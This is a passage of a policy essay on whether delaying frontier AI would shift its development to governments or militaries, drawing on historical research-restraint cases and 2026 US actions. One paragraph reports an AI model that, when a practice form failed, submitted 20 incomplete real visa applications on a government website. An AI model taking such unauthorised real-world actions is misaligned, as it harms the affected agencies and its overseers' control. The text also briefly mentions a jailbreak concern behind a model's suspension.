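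MIRI's researchers developed the idea more fully in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a much shorter account. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. The researchers assume members will distrust one another, so a shared technical body would check what each one does. The halt described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, has the same scope. Countries would first build the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use them.

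Not every treaty would bind states equally. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft of a worldwide moratorium, borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical convention bans chemical weapons for every member, while the nuclear treaty recognises five states that already had nuclear weapons and bans them for every other member. An AI treaty on the nuclear pattern would shut down most of the world's frontier projects and leave a few governments as the only lawful builders. The proposal for an "NPT for AI" from the previous section, with its US-led project, comes close to this. A longtermist who fears state control should prefer no treaty to one like this, unless the few permitted projects were much safer than the companies they replaced.

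Physical limits might bind an army more reliably than a promise would. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. A chip that stops working without permission does so whether a company or an air force owns it. But the system would not restrain a government that controlled the permissions or could order unlocked chips from a factory on its own territory, even as it restrained everyone else.

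Inspectors of a military site would also have to know what to look for. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty, Scher (2025) admitted that harmless AI work can be hard to tell from dangerous work. Armed forces have ordinary uses for large computers, such as logistics and weather forecasting, and good reasons to hide the details. A treaty could let inspectors measure how much computation a site performs without seeing what it is for, or it could bar armed forces from having the largest clusters. Governments would strongly resist the second option, but it would leave much less to argue about.

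### Limits agreed among companies

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

An agreement among laboratories would not bind a government project, because no government would be a party to it. It could still slow one down, because the US government cannot buy a model that none of its suppliers has built. But if officials were unwilling to wait, they could press a company to build a model above the agreed limit or start a project of their own. The agreement would give the company no legal ground for refusing.

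Earlier promises by companies give little reassurance. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Sanders's office lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour them. This account is hostile and was written to promote a bill, but a company that might drop a pledge under pressure from competitors might also drop it under pressure from the Pentagon. Voluntary limits do have the advantage that they create no new enforcement agency and can end quickly, which fits Bostrom's view that a leading company slowing down by itself carries little risk of militarisation.

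### Would governments leave themselves in?

Critics can accept all of this and still expect a pause to favour the state, because governments can change campaigners' proposals before enacting them. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported. A president with those views is unlikely to sign a law that stops the Pentagon from competing with China. If public pressure forced him to restrain companies, he would have good reason to insist on exempting the Pentagon.

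The bill's sponsors might also agree to a defence exemption. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of AI companies have endorsed it. Supporters could offer the exemption to win a few more votes, and legislators who cared mainly about chatbots and jobs might not see it as a serious loss. The EU's experience suggests that such a concession is likely. A government that did accept limits on itself might still violate them.

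The usual reply is that the delay could be drafted differently. I think that's right about domestic law, because Congress has bound federal agencies before. The Clean Air Act requires federal facilities to follow pollution rules to the same extent as private ones. The president may exempt a particular federal source if the "paramount interest of the United States" requires it, but normally for no more than a year at a time, and must report the exemptions to Congress. A pause drafted this way would force a president who wanted to run a military project to claim the exemption openly and keep renewing it. That is harder than relying on an ambiguous word, though it would not stop a determined president.

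The reply is weaker when one country acts alone. Legislators who would restrain OpenAI may refuse to restrain their own armed forces while a rival's continue developing AI. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object even to a mandatory pause on companies without an international agreement. That objection would be stronger against a pause that also covered the armed forces. Such a pause would best prevent a shift to the military, but it would also be the hardest to pass without a treaty, so supporters have to consider what would happen if their campaign succeeded only in part.

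To extend the earlier formula, let q be the chance that a delay, once enacted, exempts the state. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a state project building the decisive systems is 30 per cent with no delay, 55 per cent with a delay that exempts the state and 15 per cent with one that binds it. The overall chance under a delay is then 0.55q + 0.15(1 − q), which equals 30 per cent when q is 0.375. Campaigning for a delay therefore makes state control more likely on average if q is above 0.375, even if every campaigner wants a binding version, and less likely if q is below it.

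Nobody has a good estimate of q, but campaigners can lower it by supporting a bill only if it covers the armed forces, and by opposing it if that coverage is removed. The Sanders-Casar summary does not show whether its sponsors would do this.

The table compares the main designs. The last column is a judgement, assuming that each delay lasts for years and most developers obey it.

| Kind of delay | Does it bind the state? | Who enforces it? | Likely effect on who builds |
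|---|---|---|---|
| Limits agreed among companies, as Altman and Brockman suggest | No | The companies | Companies stay ahead at first; an impatient government may start its own project |
| National pause that exempts all defence work, on the pattern of the EU exclusion | No | A national regulator | Strong shift to military projects, with the same companies as contractors |
| National ban on any "person", as in the Sanders-Casar bill | Unsettled for agencies; probably yes for contractors | A new federal department | Mainly foreign developers if agencies are covered; otherwise a slow in-house state project as well |
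| Freeze on new data centres | Apparently yes, for construction only | The Energy Secretary | Whoever controls the existing chips, which could be companies or a government that claims priority |
| National ban that names the armed forces | Yes, unless the president can waive it | A regulator, with reports to Congress | Little shift to the country's own military; foreign companies and states gain |
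| Treaty that lets a few states continue | Only the other states | The permitted states and an international body | Strong shift to state projects in a few countries |
| Treaty that binds every member, as in MIRI's draft | Yes | Member states and a shared technical body | Few or no open frontier projects; the remaining builders are covert programmes and states outside the treaty |

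## What happened when earlier research was held back?

Nobody has yet imposed a long delay on frontier AI, so evidence about displacement has to come from other fields. Displacement happens when restricted work moves to developers the restriction does not reach. The atomic bomb seems to be an example. American physicists began to withhold their papers on nuclear fission in 1940, and by the end of 1942 the US Army was running the whole programme. But the Army might have taken over even if the physicists had kept publishing, and things went differently in biology, cryptography and human genetics.

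### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

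News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on this secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi later agreed to go along with the majority. By early April the plan for secrecy also had the support of a laboratory in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and two prominent British physicists.

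Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. They strongly doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees, and they feared losing credit and research money to people who published. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that the main facts were already leaking out in America. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

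This publication got governments involved. The physicist George Thomson warned the British government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Both countries then started official research programmes, and the French results may have helped to start the Soviet programme. If Joliot had accepted Szilard's plan, some of these programmes would probably have begun later.

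Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy, also campaigned for a state programme in the United States. He helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, who set up a uranium committee in October 1939. This supports Landau-Taylor's argument that people who warn officials about a technology may persuade them to build it. But Szilard went to Roosevelt because he feared a German bomb, and he would have had the same reason if he had never campaigned for secrecy.

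Effective restraint came only in 1940, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists. The committee decided which papers were safe to print, without government involvement. It restricted only publication, so physicists continued their research and shared sensitive results with a small circle of colleagues.

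Secrecy may also have hindered a rival state. Fermi and a graduate student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. A senior colleague asked them to keep the finding secret. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

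The US government spent very little on uranium research at first. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in August 1945, records a first transfer of $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved projects worth about $300,000, when a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. British and American reviews then concluded that a bomb was probably feasible. James Conant, a senior official in the government's war research, had wanted to postpone the uranium project until after the war. According to *Moving Forward* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014), he changed his mind in September 1941, when scientists showed him plans for a weapon. He told them that if anyone was going to build it, the United States had to do so before its enemies.

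The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project's large-scale work in June 1942 and of everything else by December. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, explains that the work needed military security and that the Army's engineers knew how to build large plants, and estimates that the project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The US Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* gives appropriations of $0.5 million and $14.6 million under two successive civilian bodies and $2.2 billion under the Army, so more than 99 per cent of the money came under military control.

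The physicists' restraint came before the Army's takeover but did little to cause it. A world war, fear of Germany and reports that a bomb would work were reason enough, and no university could have paid for the factories. In the earlier formula, s1 and s0 would have been almost equal. The Army still depended on the same civilian physicists and on companies such as DuPont, and nearly all of them cooperated.

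### The scientists' influence in 1945

Many of the physicists had joined because they feared a German bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of those at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence what the United States did with its own. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and so start an arms race. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. They also wrote that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone". A military censor changed those words and blotted out another sentence.

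Their doubts were common in Chicago. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes in July. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. 46 per cent chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present. The remaining 13 per cent wanted no military use in that war. The most popular option was vague, since a military demonstration in Japan could have meant bombing an army base.

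*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed, asked Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and to consider the moral responsibilities before deciding. Truman never saw it. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) traces the petition up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project and held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret. Military authorities had stopped people from circulating the petition at Oak Ridge, one of the project's production sites. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

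Groves also looked for a way to punish Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* describes a letter Groves sent to Winston Churchill's science adviser while Szilard was still gathering support. Szilard was eminent enough to escape serious harm, but the junior signers had less protection. Few of them continued in weapons work after the war, because many failed to get security clearance and others no longer wanted to build bombs.

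Not all the scientists agreed with Szilard, so the dispute was not simply between scientists and generals. Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other senior physicists advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Szilard and the other dissenters had to send their appeal through an officer who opposed it, and by July they had little bargaining power because the bomb was ready. Leaving earlier might not have helped either. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work continued without him.

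Scientists had more influence once they could campaign in public. In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a strong role in peacetime atomic research, and scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge lobbied against it. The American Physical Society credits them with persuading Truman to withdraw his support before the end of November. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that Congress rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power. The law that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 created a civilian commission instead, and the Army gave up control on 1 January 1947.

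The new commission was still part of the state, and it continued to make bombs. In 1949 its scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. The scientists had turned a military project into a civilian state project, which is a real gain for people worried about military control but a much smaller one for those who want private control.

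### Biological weapons and gene splicing

In biology, a government held back before the scientists did. On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons. But American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the original British draft (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*).

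Scientists restrained some of their own work in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, became practical in 1973. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium on such research because they thought it might be dangerous (Russo, *Reconsidering Asilomar*). In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that they were excited about making drugs such as insulin but terrified of accidentally creating a disease. The meeting led to official American safety guidelines in 1976.

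The organisers of the Asilomar meeting kept biological warfare off the agenda. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they claimed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered it, but also feared an alarmist reaction. The Soviet Union, which sent three scientists to the meeting, was building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly answered to the armed forces. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier and more resistant to drugs.

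The moratorium cannot have caused this programme, because the Soviet decision came before Berg's group called for a moratorium in 1974. Leitenberg dates the approval of the expansion to the end of 1971. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s.

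The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, early enough that it could have affected the Soviet decision, but Zilinskas does not list this among his six main reasons. He emphasises the ambitions of Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen far behind the West's. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for modern biology only if biologists promised weapons. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Soviet generals were also keen to copy new American technology. They feared war with both the United States and China, and there was a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

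Some defence officials in Moscow opposed the Soviet programme because they thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal, and Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation might have strengthened their view. The programme's supporters could reply that the United States had just moved the work into universities and companies. The Soviet security service told the country's weapons scientists that the American programme continued.

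After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to spread the same story to the Soviet Union, that a secret American programme still existed. The White House learned of this only in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision. The documents he had seen neither confirm nor refute his conclusion, and no Soviet papers about the original decision are public.

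Ovchinnikov's motives are more relevant to AI than the dates. He and his colleagues had little interest in weapons, but turned to the armed forces for money they could not get elsewhere. A delay that cut off AI companies' income while exempting the military could give the companies' researchers the same motive. American biologists never had to turn to the military for money, because their moratorium was short and civilian work soon became profitable. Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978.

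The Soviet state depended on its own civilian academicians and drew heavily on the published work of the restrained Western biologists, but it did not need those biologists themselves. Even so, progress was slow. Leitenberg notes that in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of genetically unmodified strains.

### Cryptography

A government once tried to hold back civilian research in cryptography, the science of codes, while continuing its own, much as it would under an AI pause with a national-security exemption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It had few serious rivals at home until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British equivalent, had worked out the main ideas several years earlier,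 but the British government kept this secret until 1997.

The NSA and its allies in government tried several kinds of pressure. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that discussing cryptography at international meetings might break arms export law. In 1978 officials imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's cipher device, then withdrew the order after protests. From 1981 some researchers voluntarily sent the agency their papers before publication. Voluntary secrecy had already proved effective at IBM, whose researchers discovered a powerful method of code-breaking in 1974 and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990.

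These measures slowed civilian cryptographers but could not stop them. The cryptographers needed little more than paper and ordinary computers, people abroad could do the same work, and banks and internet companies wanted strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread to other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, an NSA design that let the government recover users' keys. A researcher found a way around the recovery system in 1994, and few people bought the chip. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is protected speech, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of its export controls. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had also secretly tried to weaken commercial encryption.

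The NSA already had a programme, so the restrictions did not create a state one. They also failed to keep civilians out, even though the state had a long lead, legal powers and a good reason to use them. A government could probably restrain AI companies more easily, since inspectors can find a large data centre but not every mathematician with a computer. But once somebody releases a trained model, a government would have as little hope of recalling it as it had of recalling PGP.

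### Cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings, and many countries later made human cloning a crime. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since.

Scientists also held back from editing human embryos to make babies who would pass the genetic changes on to their own children. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to do this until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society had reached broad agreement. That month, Congress stopped the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it.

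One researcher at a Chinese university, He Jiankui, ignored the restraint. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He had links to private companies, but there is no sign that he was working for the army. The US director of national intelligence claimed in 2020 that China had tested biological enhancements on soldiers, but he published no evidence, and tests on adults would be a different kind of research from editing embryos.

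Armed forces have had little reason to edit human embryos. Geneticists don't know which changes would produce a better soldier, and an edited child would take nearly two decades to reach military age. A government could probably do the laboratory work, since He Jiankui needed only a small team. Researchers could also keep studying embryos legally in several countries without a military sponsor. This case shows that restraint does not always lead to a military project, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because armed forces already use it.

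### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was there a civilian restraint? | Did it cause the state programme? | Was the military value clear? | Could the state do without the civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission in the United States | Yes, on publication from 1940; research continued | Hardly: the war and the reviews of 1941 explain the takeover | Yes, by late 1941 | No |
| Recombinant DNA and Soviet biological weapons | Yes, a short moratorium and then safety rules | No: the Soviet decision came first | Soviet planners thought so; the US government did not | It could do without Western biologists, but not its own |
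| Cryptography in the United States | Yes, but the state tried to impose it | No: the NSA already existed | Yes | Yes, though civilians became serious rivals |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Yes, through professional limits and laws | No known programme | No | Probably |

Military value explains the state programmes better than civilian restraint does. Governments pursued fission, biological weapons and codes because they saw a use for them, and they had started or were already interested before civilians held back. If the same is true of AI, much of the demand for a state project would exist without a delay. A delay could still change how soon one starts and whether it overtakes the companies, much as the silence about carbon may have set back the German reactor programme.

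Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and famous cases may not be typical. People remember the physicists' secrecy because a bomb followed it. Other scientists may have quietly dropped dangerous work without a military programme following, and those cases would be less well known. Secret state programmes would bias the record the other way, because they would be missing from it. Outsiders did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme until a scientist defected in 1989, and GCHQ hid its discovery for more than 20 years. The absence of a known military cloning project is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

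AI companies also differ from the physics laboratories of 1940. Physicists needed the Army's money to build at full scale, while AI companies already have large data centres, paying customers and armed forces that buy from them, so a government may be able to get what it wants through contracts instead of a takeover. The companies also have much more to lose from a delay. Breit's committee asked physicists to postpone publication, and Berg's group asked biologists to wait for safety rules. Neither told a large, profitable industry to stop for years while its military customers stayed free to hire its staff.

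## Are governments taking control of AI without any delay?

If a government would have taken control of frontier AI anyway, a delay did not cause it. The events of 2026 give some evidence about this no-delay baseline (s0 in the earlier formula), because no delay was in force and companies kept releasing stronger models. The US government had cut its oversight of AI in January 2025, yet it spent much of 2026 rebuilding that oversight. It mostly gained power over releases, and very little over how companies train their models.

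### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to pay little attention until AI did something that shocked them. They would then refuse to let a start-up control a technology that could decide wars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner compared this with the Manhattan Project, but he said the government would not have to own anything. The companies might merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, or work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

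Later that year Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at Convergence Analysis, called forecasts of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive". By their count, frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which made it unlike any industry that a government had nationalised before. They expected officials to choose among partial measures and add more as their security worries grew, a process they called soft nationalisation. They listed thirteen groups of measures, including inspections, government shareholdings, limits on customers and rules about staff.

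### Early access to models

In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and for more than a year his administration left frontier developers largely alone. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's later change of course to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A legal commentary on Mondaq also identifies new model capabilities as the catalyst.

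Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

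The government gained an early look at the strongest models and some influence over who else saw them early. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a military agency decides which models need special treatment. But companies could decline to take part, and the order gave officials no power over training. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it creates, such as the classified tests and the review period. A later law could require companies to use them.

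The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. That clause is narrower than it looks, because another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had under other laws, including export control.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for all customers to ensure compliance.

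Anthropic believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that a standard this strict would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

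The events leading up to the directive show the limits of the new voluntary system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had first asked Anthropic, without success, to hold back the release. Ten days after an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the government used export control law to get much the same result. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls.

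Anthropic restored access on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Developers usually use "alignment" to mean that a model follows their own intentions. If officials can keep a model off the market until it suits the national interest, they could use that power to control what the model is for. Lutnick's remark is weak evidence that this happened to Fable.

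The government had shown that it could take a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in one evening, without a new law. The directive concerned foreigners, so it did not give the government a general right to approve models for Americans. The government also could not tell Anthropic what to train, although locking out foreign employees interfered with the company's use of its models.

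Next, in late June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on 8 July.

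People disagree about whether this arrangement amounts to licensing. A White House official told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on GPT-5.6 that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had not published its framework for reviewing models as of October. The official may have been right about what the June order requires, and Conner may have been right about how companies behave, since a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight has good reason to ask for permission anyway.

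But the government's power over releases depends heavily on its willingness to threaten. No statute sets out when officials may hold back a model or for how long. A president who lost interest could let the arrangement lapse, much as Trump ended Biden's testing rules in a day.

### Shares and a draft bill

On the day Trump signed the June order, Senator Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have votes and seats on the companies' boards. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sanders wanted the government to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans.

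Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies too. Altman had pitched the idea in early 2025, and officials had already held preliminary talks with AI executives about companies handing over shares voluntarily. The returns would go to public purposes such as payments to households. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, estimated that Trump's administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

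Sanders's bill would give the state a large share of control, while the deal Trump described might give it little more than income. Neither the bill nor the talks transferred any shares in June, so the government gained no power from them that month. But they showed that a government stake had support on both the left and the right, and that at least one leading company was willing to offer one.

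A draft bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review, which reported the wording, treats it as an early sign of contingency planning. As a draft, the bill confers no powers. The wording matters mainly because American politicians have rarely wanted to be seen planning nationalisation.

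### The Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal safety controls. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to deal with the companies. Two of its four leaders hold security posts. Jay Clayton, who chairs it, is the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael is an undersecretary at the Pentagon. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary among the other members.

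The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. They put Michael in charge of a system through which companies would warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures.

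Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic reported this itself, and that the task force then told all developers to disclose such incidents immediately.

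In December the six companies each agreed to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. These commitments remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

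The task force gave the government a central office for frontier AI, a promise of information about failures, and some influence over companies' internal safety arrangements. It did not give the government its own chips, models or researchers, or a new legal power to stop a training run. Some of the influence may return to the industry, as Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let the companies set up a body to regulate themselves.

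Congress might give the government firmer powers. By early December, members had proposed three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, as the strongest. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

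### How the forecasts have fared

The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction has not passed, but so far he has predicted the government's alarm more accurately than its response. A leap in capability did change the mind of an administration that had wanted to leave AI companies alone. But nobody has merged the leading laboratories or moved their core researchers to a secure site. The closest step is Anthropic's placement of engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China, as The Cairo Review reports. Those engineers are helping the agency use a model that Anthropic built for its own reasons.

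His looser version, in which companies act like defence contractors, is much closer to what has happened. It is also harder to disprove, because the companies already sell to the armed forces and someone could announce that "the project" had begun when little had changed.

Cheng and Katzke described the pattern better. Officials used several tools from their list within a few months, and each time stopped once they had what they wanted. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list's thirteen groups are broad enough to cover almost anything a government might do to an AI company. Cheng and Katzke look partly wrong in thinking the government might control security uses closely while leaving commercial ones fairly free, since the two most forceful interventions of 2026 both affected ordinary commercial products. They also expected Washington not to slow frontier research without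 an agreement that included rivals such as China. That has held up so far, as officials delayed releases by a few weeks but did not restrict training.

### How China controls its laboratories without owning them

The Chinese government has much more power over private companies than the American government does, and The Cairo Review argues that it therefore has less need to seize them. Officials can instead use what The Cairo Review calls steering. They require companies to register their models, and they can open cybersecurity reviews, direct state purchases, allocate computing power and give informal instructions that any sensible executive follows.

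The state also builds much of what the laboratories depend on. State-owned enterprises are expanding their computing centres, and the current five-year plan covers public purchases of computing services, evaluation of models and national monitoring of computing capacity. A laboratory that wants cheap chips and government customers has to follow official priorities, even if it is privately owned.

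Seizing a laboratory could harm its performance, because China's best companies need elite engineers, contact with researchers elsewhere, paying customers and room to experiment. A nationalised laboratory might have all the chips it needed and still fall behind if its best people left and the rest spent their time reporting to officials.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would consider tougher measures if an indispensable laboratory resisted guidance, or if a model contributed to a serious security or political crisis. A confrontation over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, or the discovery that companies were moving their computing abroad could also prompt them. Even then, it says, Beijing would probably tighten licences and party supervision first, and turn to formal nationalisation only if those steps failed.

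It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American agencies openly use American models. The Chinese armed forces reveal little about their suppliers, so this lack of evidence means less than it would in the United States. Still, it complicates the assumption that AI is private in the United States and military in China.

The Chinese state already has extensive control over AI without any delay, so a delay in China could shift much less power from companies to officials than one in the United States could. But a delay that covered only American companies would make a Chinese laboratory, and so one steered by the state, more likely to build the decisive systems.

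### Obstacles to a full takeover

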